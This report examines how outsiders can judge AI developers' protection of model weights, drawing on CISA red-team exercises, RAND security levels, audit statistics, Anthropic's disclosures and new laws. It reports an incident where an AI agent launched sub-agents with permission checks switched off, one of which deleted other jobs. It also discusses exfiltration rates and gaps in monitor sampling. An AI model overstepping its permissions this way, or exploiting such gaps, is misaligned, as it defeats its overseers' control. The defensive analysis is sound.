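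The first of the five had what CISA (2023) called a mature cyber posture, yet it did not detect CISA's team during three months of testing. At the end, the testers staged 13 conspicuous events that should have provoked a response. Seven of the first eight drew no reported reaction, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside computer. One event led staff to isolate a machine and examine it. A request for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one of its two targets. The team had a workable plan for reaching the other but ran out of time.

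The team imitated a state attacker for about five months without warning the federal agency, then spent three months working with its defenders. It found passwords for several powerful accounts in a file that a former employee had left on an open network drive. Nobody had changed two of these passwords in over eight years, and the accounts were not enrolled in the agency's identity management system. That system did hamper the team elsewhere, so an auditor who tested it on enrolled accounts would have seen it work.

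A bug in one of the team's tools then sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and CISA found that the agency's monitoring did not treat this as unusual. At that pace, a thief would need 13 afternoons to take a tenth of a 1-terabyte model, the share RAND assumes may be enough.

At the operator in the 2024 account, the security team had warned about outdated software on a web server, and management had accepted the risk. After an outside researcher broke in through the flaw, the organisation installed a firewall as a compensating control but left it in monitoring mode, so it did not block attacks. An auditor working from documents could have found the recorded risk, the management decision and the substitute control all in order, but CISA's team found that it could still enter the server.

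It entered through a small program, probably left over from that earlier research, that let outsiders send commands to the server. Testers can therefore weaken the security of the organisation they test, so a developer should have someone confirm that the testers have removed everything they installed.

One of the staged events tested a single control, an alert for new accounts with full administrator rights. The team created such accounts, and no alert appeared because somebody had switched it off. After staff switched it on, the team repeated the action and the alert worked. The control existed and was well designed, but it had not been operating.

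*Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated attacks* (Starks, 2026) describes nearly identical attacks on two organisations at the same time. At the government-sector organisation, the testers got into the security staff's email and watched alerts about their own activity arrive and go unanswered. Thousands of false alarms, some rated more serious, had buried the real ones. At the water utility, the testers entered three computers, which staff isolated after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

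WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's security body, attributes the difference to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget. An AI developer would need to respond with similar speed, because a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy 7.5 per cent of a 2-terabyte file in 20 minutes.

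*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that both organisations, including the utility, lost full control of their networks. After the utility caught the first break-in, insiders gave the testers a machine with the access they would have had if nobody had noticed, an approach CISA calls "assume breach". From there the team reached every employee's email, helped by passwords stored in plain text and accounts that required no second proof of identity. The utility was good at detecting intruders but much worse at limiting them once they were inside, a weakness that a test ending after 20 minutes would have missed.

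The 2024 account needs similar care. The defenders began hunting for intruders only after CISA had officially notified them of the flaw. They then removed the team from all but four machines. At that stage, the testers and their contacts agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the team and only watch. The team's later progress therefore shows what an attacker could reach if defenders did not intervene. Interpreting such a report requires knowing when either side got help.

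### Threat-led testing in European finance

CISA mostly tests organisations that ask. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes attack testing compulsory for some financial firms. Authorities select the firms, largely by their importance to the financial system. Each firm must normally undergo a threat-led penetration test, which is a red-team exercise against live systems, at least every three years. The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks published in 2018 and later revised to match DORA.

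First, a small control team inside the firm agrees with the authority on which critical functions to test, and keeps the test secret from the firm's defenders. An outside intelligence provider then studies which criminals or states attack similar firms, how they work, and what they could learn about this one. The provider uses this research to write attack scenarios, and the control team selects at least three. The testers spend at least 12 weeks carrying them out. If they get stuck, the control team can give them limited help, so that one strong control at the point of entry doesn't keep them from testing the others. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm plans how to fix the weaknesses they found.

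The intelligence step keeps the firm from choosing an attacker it already knows it can stop. Without that step, an AI developer might ask for a test of its login page because it is confident the page is secure. Under DORA, firms are also expected to include outside technology suppliers that support the functions under test, and several clients may test a shared supplier together. This addresses a gap that CISA described after its team moved from the federal agency into a partner's network. Regular assessments and audits rarely test such routes because of who owns the networks, what the contracts allow and how little suppliers disclose.

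After the test, the authority attests that the firm carried it out as the law requires. TIBER-EU has no pass mark, so a firm can receive the attestation even if the attack succeeded. A customer who treats the attestation as proof of security makes the same mistake as one who looks only for a SOC 2 badge.

An AI developer could use most of this approach. The intelligence step would be the weakest part, because very few thefts of model weights are known, while banks have decades of recorded attacks to learn from. The intelligence provider would have to rely on thefts of other trade secrets and on lists such as RAND's 38 attack vectors. The scenarios might include a syndicate breaking in through a cloud supplier and a competitor paying an engineer for a copy of the weights.

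### What RAND's benchmarks require of testers

The tests in RAND's lists get harder as the assumed attackers become more capable. At SL1, the developer's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review the system and carry out a penetration test before anyone considers it secure.

At SL3, the list calls for an elite external team with enough money for complicated attacks. The developer gives this team the system's design and code, employee credentials so it can act as an insider, and any further access it requests to test other parts of the system. The team pays special attention to the software through which staff use the weights. The developer's own security team also runs penetration tests continuously. Testing covers the buildings as well as the computers.

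Giving testers the design and code on the first day means they don't have to spend much of a test lasting a few weeks finding out how the system works. Real attackers can have the same knowledge, since a syndicate can spend months learning about the system and an insider already knows it.

RAND also wants testers to test each security layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole. SL3 requires two independent layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If the testers never get past the first layer, they learn nothing about the second, so someone has to let them through, as insiders did at the water utility. How much the second layer adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. If each of two layers fails one time in five, a thief gets past both 4 per cent of the time if the failures are unrelated, but up to 20 per cent if both layers rely on the same login system.

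At SL4 the outside team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. The developer also tests whether an attacker who had already reached the weights could get them out. Software placed inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. Separately, a team starts at the server that stores the weights and searches for ways to get information out. This is the most direct of RAND's tests because it does not depend on guessing how the attacker got in. SL5 adds a dedicated group of top specialists who look for undiscovered flaws.

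The lists specify who should test and with what access, but they give no figure for the SL3 team's funding and no length for the attack. A developer could hire an excellent team for two weeks and claim to have met the requirement. An outsider would therefore need to know the budget, the length of the attack and any access the developer refused to judge the test.

### What a failed attack is worth

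A successful attack is strong evidence because it shows that, on the day of the test, someone with no more skill, money and starting access than the testers could reach the target. The developer can still dispute how likely a real attacker would be to find the same route.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer reports that five independent attempts to take the weights all failed. The formula for an audit sample without deviations applies here too, with p as each attempt's chance of succeeding:

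(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

At 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate could therefore be as high as 45 per cent.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Few developers would pay for 59 red-team exercises. Even a 5 per cent success rate per attack would not be reassuring, because a thief who made ten independent attempts would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

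The table also favors the developer, because it assumes the attempts are independent. If the same team makes all five attempts with the same tools and ideas, the last four may add little to what the first one showed. An attempt by a second team with a different background would probably add more than a fifth attempt by the first team.

The success rate also depends on the testers, and a more capable attacker would succeed more often. Six testers working for 12 weeks provide 72 person-weeks of effort. An OC4 operation, as RAND defines it, has state support and 100 people working for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. Giving the testers access to the design and code narrows this gap, but they still lack a stock of undisclosed software flaws and influence over a chip supplier. If an ordinary commercial team fails to break in, that is therefore some evidence that the controls would stop OC2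 attackers, but hardly any that they would stop OC4 attackers.

Testers also have to obey rules that thieves ignore. They cannot threaten an engineer's family, and they need permission before they attack a supplier. Giving the team employee credentials partly makes up for this, because the team can then find out what a bribed engineer could take, though not how easy it would be to bribe one. The developer may also set limits of its own, such as putting the old test cluster out of bounds because an outage there would disrupt research. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI developers be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge, which would at least let a team follow a promising route out of the area it started in.

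Test results also go out of date. The testers first got into the federal agency through a flaw that had gone unrepaired for three months. A team that came six months earlier might have had to find another way in, and might have failed. AI agents have since made some hacking skills much easier to come by, so an attack that was too hard for a team two years ago may be within reach of a less experienced one today.

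A developer can make a failed simulated attack more informative by reporting why each attempt failed. The testers in 2022 did not get into either of the infrastructure operator's target systems, but a control stopped them in only one case. In the 2024 account, the team sent tailored emails to 13 people, one of whom opened the harmful files. A protective measure that the team had not known about stopped the files from working, which counts in the organisation's favour, but nobody read the alert it produced.

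A successful simulated attack should change an outsider's opinion of a developer's security more than a failed one, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose half of all developers protect their weights well, and a team can break into 60 per cent of the badly protected ones and 5 per cent of the well protected ones. If the team gets in, the chance that the developer is badly protected rises from 50 to 92 per cent. If it fails, the chance that the developer is well protected rises only from 50 to 70 per cent. Failure by a more skilled team would be stronger evidence of good protection, which is the main reason to insist on an elite team.

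### Why auditors still need records

A red team might try five routes in 12 weeks and stop when one works. It has no reason to check whether staff followed the two-approval rule on all 400 requests, and if it gets in through a research server, it may never test the rule. The records cover every request in the year, including those from the nine months when no testers were present. They can also show weaknesses that no attacker used, such as the 12 late approvals.

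Simulated attacks barely test some controls. The yearly review of who can access the weights, the deletion of old checkpoints and the expiry of waivers all reduce the number of routes to the weights before an attack begins. A red team may notice the results if these controls fail badly, but it cannot tell whether staff carried them out on time at every site. A developer could also stop carrying them out after passing the test.

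Audits and simulated attacks are most useful when the findings of each guide the other. After CISA's testers found one alert switched off, an auditor could use the change log to find out who had switched it off, for how long, and whether other alerts were off too. If testers found one unread warning, an auditor could sample the year's warnings and count how many nobody opened. Audit findings can also guide simulated attacks. The engineers who made copies before the second approval all did so at night, so the next red team should try at night too.

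## What AI developers have documented and what outsiders have checked

Because customers and governments seldom see a developer's audit records or red-team results, they have to judge how well it protects its model weights mainly from what it publishes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more on this subject than its main competitors, so its documents are the best evidence of how fully an outsider can answer the four questions about a control.

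The most detailed of them is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, released in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own set of stricter protections, distinct from RAND's SL3. Under its security standard, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

| Question | What Anthropic has published | What an outsider would still need |
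|---|---|---|
| Presence | Short descriptions of the main controls, out of more than 100 | Which systems each control covers |
| Design | A statement that outside auditors examined the initial design and suggested improvements | The auditors' names, their findings and the changes that followed |
| Operation | A list of certificates, and accounts of some failures | Deviation rates, and the number and age of open exceptions |
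| Resistance | A list of attackers the standard does and does not cover, and a statement that testers simulate attacks | The goal, length and result of each test |

### Controls that Anthropic describes

One of Anthropic's controls closely resembles the fictional developer's two-approval rule. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. If the software enforces this, nobody can copy the weights first and get approval the next morning. But the description omits what the second person sees before agreeing and whether an administrator could switch the rule off.

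Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) again lists the rule among ten notable controls and withholds some details of it for public safety. This precaution is sensible, but it keeps outsiders from judging the design.

Colleagues who approve access to the weights may become careless, because they presumably see few malicious requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do a similar review, because the agent usually shows them any command that is not on a list of allowed ones before running it. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because users almost never see a malicious one and become less careful. An assessor could use dummy requests to find out whether colleagues who approve access have become careless too.

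Anthropic has published test results of this kind for the AI model that monitors its coding agents. The monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks in one set, 98 per cent of 46 in another and all 37 in a third. The appendix on weight security contains no comparable figures.

The limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights depends more on a number than any other control does. In May 2025, Anthropic called this limit preliminary and expected it to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to take the weights unnoticed. It did not publish the rate. To make a 2-terabyte file take 30 days to copy, a developer would have to hold total outgoing traffic to about 6 megabits per second, roughly what one high-definition video stream uses. A thief who needed only a tenth of the file would finish in three days. By February 2026, Anthropic described the control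 as making large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", but that description could also fit a limit a hundred times higher.

Outsiders also find it hard to track a planned control across documents. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned measures, which remains in the policy history kept by Anthropic (2026). The list included fake weights as bait for intruders and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. RAND's SL3 list also requires such tools. The May 2025 report mentions bait systems in general terms. The research tools are not among the ten controls in the February 2026 report. They may be among the other controls, or Anthropic may have postponed them.

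Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks in May 2025, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that its standard expected. This figure measures the effort going into security but gives little indication of whether any particular control works.

### The audit that the 2024 policy expected

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that Anthropic wrote for itself. The October 2024 version, which Anthropic changed only slightly before activating ASL-3, required the company to develop plans for auditing the design and implementation of its security programme. Anthropic expected these audits to include independent validation of the risk assessment, "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls" and broad, periodic tests by expert red-teamers.

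Such a programme would produce evidence on design, operation and resistance, and few security policies require all three. However, the requirement was only to have plans, so Anthropic could satisfy it before any auditor had started testing.

The audit section of the May 2025 report describes less than Anthropic expected in its policy. Outside auditors had examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements that Anthropic called important. Anthropic did not name the auditors, describe their suggestions or say how many it had adopted. It wrote, without giving results, that red-team exercises had helped it find oversights, and that penetration testers and participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, would keep probing its systems.

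The report does not describe a sampling-based audit of the ASL-3 controls. Anthropic did hold a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and the accountant may have sampled some of the same controls, depending on the scope of the examination. The section does not give that scope.

Anthropic also listed remaining work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so it had activated the standard while some of these were still open. The company had warned that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect, and an organisation that introduces 100 controls at once is unlikely to avoid exceptions. But Anthropic's wording could describe three exceptions on an old test server or 300 across the training clusters. Readers would have learned much more from the number of people who, counting all exceptions, could reach the weights while acting alone.

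### Attackers outside the standard

The ASL-3 standard covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some insiders, and state programmes that attack many targets with untargeted methods. It leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws.

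Anthropic said it excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The standard addressed the risk that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a state with its own weapons scientists needs that help less. The argument is reasonable for that risk but weaker for other uses of a stolen model, such as hacking or speeding up a rival's AI research. It also does not cover a state that steals the weights and then loses control of them.

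Anthropic's standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a broader group than the term suggests because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. The group includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers only insiders who have no such access. At the fictional developer, every engineer entitled to file a copy request would count as sophisticated.

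Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion that day, calling the change a minor revision to a footnote, and activated ASL-3 later that month. RAND's SL3 is meant to thwart insiders with significant access, so a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on this point.

Under this definition, an employee who is given access to the weights is no longer in the group the standard covers. A developer could give 26 more people access, as the fictional one did through its exceptions, and none of them would count as an attacker it had promised to stop. The standard does separately call for minimising access, and two-party control should hinder a dishonest engineer whether or not the standard covers them. But an auditor who tested only against the listed attackers would have no reason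 to check how close such an engineer could come to stealing the weights.

### The dispute over cloud partners

Customers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these companies' machines process Claude's weights. Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models. In a public online discussion, a critic questioned whether Anthropic could be meeting a standard that covers corporate espionage if people at these companies could obtain the weights.

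One possible answer was that senior executives at the cloud companies necessarily have authorised access because Anthropic uses their machines. They would then count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard does not cover. The critic found this reading very confusing because it seemed to imply that Anthropic would not consider it a security incident if the head of a competing company downloaded Claude's weights and studied them.

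A member of Anthropic's staff replied that a theft can be a security incident even if the standard does not cover the attacker. The staff member thought Anthropic was highly protected against the groups the standard does cover, including partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and was broadly following the letter and spirit of the standard. They added that this was an impression, that the decision was someone else's, and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

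The two sides disagree partly about how to classify someone at a cloud company who can reach the weights. That person might count as a corporate spy, whom the standard covers, or as an insider with access, whom it does not. The staff member is right that leaving an attacker out of a standard does not mean tolerating the theft. But the critic's concern still holds, because a standard that omits the people best placed to take the weights gives little assurance that they won't.

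They also disagree about how many people at each cloud company could obtain usable weights and what would stop them, and neither has settled the question. The May 2025 report states a requirement that partners have controls equivalent to Anthropic's, such as access approval, audit logging and protection against insiders. An auditor could test whether they meet it by asking each partner for a list of people and software with access to the machines' memory and to the keys that decrypt the weights, and then trying to start copying the weights from one of those accounts. The result would be more useful than further argument about who counts as an insider.

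### The 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It kept the ASL-3 label and the aim of stopping most attackers, but dropped the lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but remains free to change the particular measures.

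There is a good argument for letting Anthropic replace listed controls with "equally or more robust" ones, because attack methods change and a fixed list can oblige a security team to maintain a control that no longer helps. But an outside auditor can check a list item by item, while deciding whether a substitute is "equally or more robust" requires a judgement about the whole system, which Anthropic will usually make itself.

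The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could substitute for scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself commits to protecting such models at least as strongly as ASL-3 requires. It argues that a developer that stopped alone to meet the higher standard could let less careful competitors take the lead. The recommendation is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has reached SL4.

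About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time and that the chief executive approved them without examining the tool that controls access to the weights. The policy's governance commitments do not include a sampling-based audit of security controls like the one Anthropic expected under the 2024 version.

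Anthropic now publishes its security plans in a separate roadmap. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company also wrote in the roadmap that security depends on the weakest link. If so, any improvements it leaves unfinished may matter more than those it completes. The company thinks it plausible that its AI systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before that target date. Its policy recommends security close to SL4 for that situation too.

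A company that grades its own security goals has room to decide what counts as completed. Anthropic set a goal of exploring how it would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the project as completed on 30 September. The company built prototype environments to measure how much productivity would fall and made an inventory of the controls it would need, but did not focus on the physical ones. The grade is defensible because the inventory was the part with a deadline, and Anthropic disclosed what it had left out. Still, a reader who saw only the word "completed" could assume that the isolated environment had matching physical controls.

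### Outside review of the risk reports

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's protections and disclose noteworthy deviations from what the previous report described. This commitment is useful because a developer has no reason to mention deviations in its marketing, but Anthropic decides which ones are noteworthy.

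Outsiders have examined parts of these reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It published one review of the text it originally received and another that anticipated changes to the public version, so readers can see what difference the review made. The review did not cover weight security.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers models above the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must see nearly all of the unredacted text. Because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the choice of reviewer, the reviewers' independence is better protected than a SOC 2 auditor's.

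However, the policy calls for expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour. Someone with that background might critique a biology test very well but not know how to look for an unregistered copy of the weights. For the part of the report on weight security, Anthropic would need to choose a reviewer who also has experience of security testing.

The trust can also request a review at any time. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

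### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

The 186-page August report covers February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, describes the report's appendix on weight security. The appendix again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, but they cannot tell whether two-party approval is one of the six.

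Anthropic also wrote that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet protect its weights from states with new kinds of attack. It expects the problem to get harder because new computing sites bring uneven security, attackers' capabilities improve faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways to access its models.

The report disclosed an access control gap that Anthropic has since closed. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026. By then the route had been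 open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them.

The contractors did not get the weights, because an API key lets someone use a model while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can also cancel a key. Anthropic did so within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, but the access had gone undetected for weeks. A thief who had access to the weights for that long would have needed only a few hours to copy them, and nobody could have revoked the copy.

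A larger failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic ran all traffic from its human feedback vendors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

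This failure exposed no weights, but it is the clearest public example of a documented ASL-3 protection that was not operating everywhere. Anthropic had tested the filters and relied on them in its February 2026 report when it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. But the filters had been off for one group of users since the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. An auditor who sampled the filters' warnings would have found none from the vendors and could have taken this for good behaviour. Finding the gap would have required starting from the traffic and checking whether each part of it passed through the filters.

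In a third case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents, so Anthropic learned of the problem from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

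ai.rud.is does not mention weights on that cluster. Even so, the way the incident came to light is worrying for weight security, because an agent that copied a file would have left nothing missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the switched-off permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

Where monitoring exists, it may cover only a small share of activity. Anthropic's monitor checked 0.2 per cent of one category of internal traffic in which models use software tools. If an agent made 100 such requests and the monitor sampled at random, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of missing all of them (0.998^100). Other categories had much higher coverage, up to every request. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some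 of which Anthropic has fixed. At least some findings from this outside test are public, and readers would learn a good deal from a similar account of an attempt to take the weights.

Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures, since a careless reader would think better of a developer that published nothing. For the same reason, outsiders cannot rank developers by the number of known failures.

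### Which systems the certificates cover

Besides its SOC 2 Type 2 report, Anthropic listed certificates for ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (its counterpart for managing AI systems) and CSA STAR Level 2 (for cloud security). Anthropic did not state in the list which systems any of them covers.

A developer can define the scope of an audit as the product that customers use. The auditor then examines the servers that answer customers' requests and the staff who maintain them. Those servers hold copies of the weights, so the audit is relevant to theft. But the training cluster, checkpoints, research servers and unreleased models could all be outside the scope. In 2025, for example, OpenAI described its SOC 2 report as covering its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Such a description is not evidence that an auditor tested who could copy a model during training.

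In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and the two ISO standards "while extending these to address AI-specific risks to model weights". If Anthropic had to extend the standards to cover these risks, a certificate under the standards alone does not show that the extensions work.

A customer can find out what the audits covered by asking for the system description in the SOC 2 report and the scope statement on the ISO certificate. The customer can then ask whether the auditor tested any system that holds the weights of an unreleased model.

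### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Four other large developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. These consist mostly of aims and plans, and some would be easier for an outsider to test than others.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for third-party auditors to check regularly that security controls comply with standards and are robust against identified threats. This provision is the closest to Anthropic's 2024 audit clause. To use it as evidence, a reader would need to know who the auditors were, which systems they examined and what they found.

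Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied its recommendations to RAND's scale, starting at SL2 and rising for more dangerous capabilities. This gives an outside tester a class of attacker to imitate. But the framework does not show that an independent team has tested whether Google's systems reach the recommended levels.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework promised to restrict access to its highest-risk models and to protect them against hacking and theft. For the most dangerous category, it limited this promise to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta has also released the weights of many models for anyone to download, so theft is not a concern for those models.

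Elon Musk's company xAI made the boldest claim, writing in its August 2025 framework that it had put in place security standards sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This is a claim about resistance to attack, which a red team imitating a criminal syndicate could test. Without such a test, outsiders learn less from it than from Anthropic's admission that some controls still had exceptions, which at least identifies something that needs repair.

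### A break-in that stops short of the weights

Suppose outsiders break into the fictional developer's business systems through a supplier's software and read staff records and internal messages. An auditor who examined only the systems the developer runs itself could have missed that route, and a list of certificates would not have revealed it. The developer then announces that the intruders did not reach the model weights.

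Even if the announcement is accurate, the break-in is weak evidence of whether the weights were well protected. Network segmentation, one of the ten controls Anthropic lists, is meant to keep an intruder in a less sensitive system from reaching a more sensitive one. It may have stopped the intruders at the fictional developer, or they may never have tried to go further. If they had tried, they might have found a password in an internal message or used the staff records to choose an engineer to bribe or impersonate.

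The developer could give a red team the access that the intruders gained and ask it to take a dummy file stored under the same protections as the weights. The team's report would show which control, if any, stopped the team and how long the developer's staff took to notice.

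## What laws and audit schemes ask developers to show

Until recently, AI developers decided for themselves what to disclose about the protection of their weights. California now requires the largest ones to publish their security practices, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. The European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act, and six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Of these four, only the European code bases its security requirements on the attackers that a developer intends to withstand.

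| Requirement | What the developer must show | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Presence: a published description of its practices. It must also follow them (operation), but needs no outside proof | The state attorney general, if a problem comes to light | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same, with outside evidence of operation from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
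| EU code of practice | Design: measures that meet a stated security goal. Some evidence of resistance, from red-team exercises | The European Commission | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Presence: internal standards for safety controls | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | No penalty |

### California and Illinois

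The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition however capable it is, though a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" weights presumably include those of a model that customers already use, if the developer has not given out the weights themselves.

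SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. If the fictional developer wrote in its framework that two people approve every copy before copying begins, each of its 12 late approvals would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If it wrote "appropriate approval" instead, the same 12 copies would probably not violate it. The law therefore requires controls to operate but gives developers a reason to describe them vaguely. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about the framework helps a little, because a developer would be at risk if it published the strict version while knowing about 20 copies made under a waiver.

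*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and letting government bodies verify their claims. The state has few occasions to verify claims about weight security, however. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and a developer has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer therefore has no duty under this provision to report a theft before such harm occurs, and by then investigators might be unable to connect the harm to the theft. Singer and colleagues think California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

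Employees may be a better source. If staff who manage the risk of such incidents have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, SB 53 protects them when they tell the attorney general. A security engineer who found that the published approval rule was switched off could report it without waiting for a theft.

Illinois closely followed California's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed Act kept the clause on unreleased weights. Illinois also kept California's narrow definition of a reportable theft, but shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

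Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois Act's audit duty as having no equivalent in California or New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. In the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028. During 2027, large developers mainly have to file a statement identifying themselves, their owners and a contact, and publish reports when they release new models.

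From 2028, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Since compliance includes following the framework, the auditor must examine what the developer does as well as its documents. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. Unless the developer redacts these details, readers could learn whether the auditor compared approvals with storage logs or only read the policy.

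Several features could still produce a weak audit:

- The auditor tests the developer against a framework that the developer wrote.
- The Act promises access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention testing systems, so an auditor may have to negotiate for permission to submit a copy request with one approval.
- The required technical expertise is in the safety of frontier models, and someone with that background may never have searched a storage system for forgotten checkpoints.
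- An auditor could decide that 388 proper approvals out of 400 amount to substantial compliance.

To keep the auditor independent, the Act forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as it does for a SOC 2 report. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. A developer that sought out a lenient auditor would therefore still have to publish some of the auditor's work.

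### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. Providers can show that they do this by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025).

A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter first defines a security goal that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. The developer then adopts the code's listed measures, or others that achieve the same objectives. One listed measure is a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. An auditor could compare this register with a search of the developer's storage, which is the test most likely to find an old checkpoint left on a research server.

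The code also calls for red-team exercises, which provide some evidence of whether a developer's security controls can resist attack. But the developer sets its own security goal, and the Commission would have to look at the testers' budget, time and access to judge how much evidence a failed attack provides.
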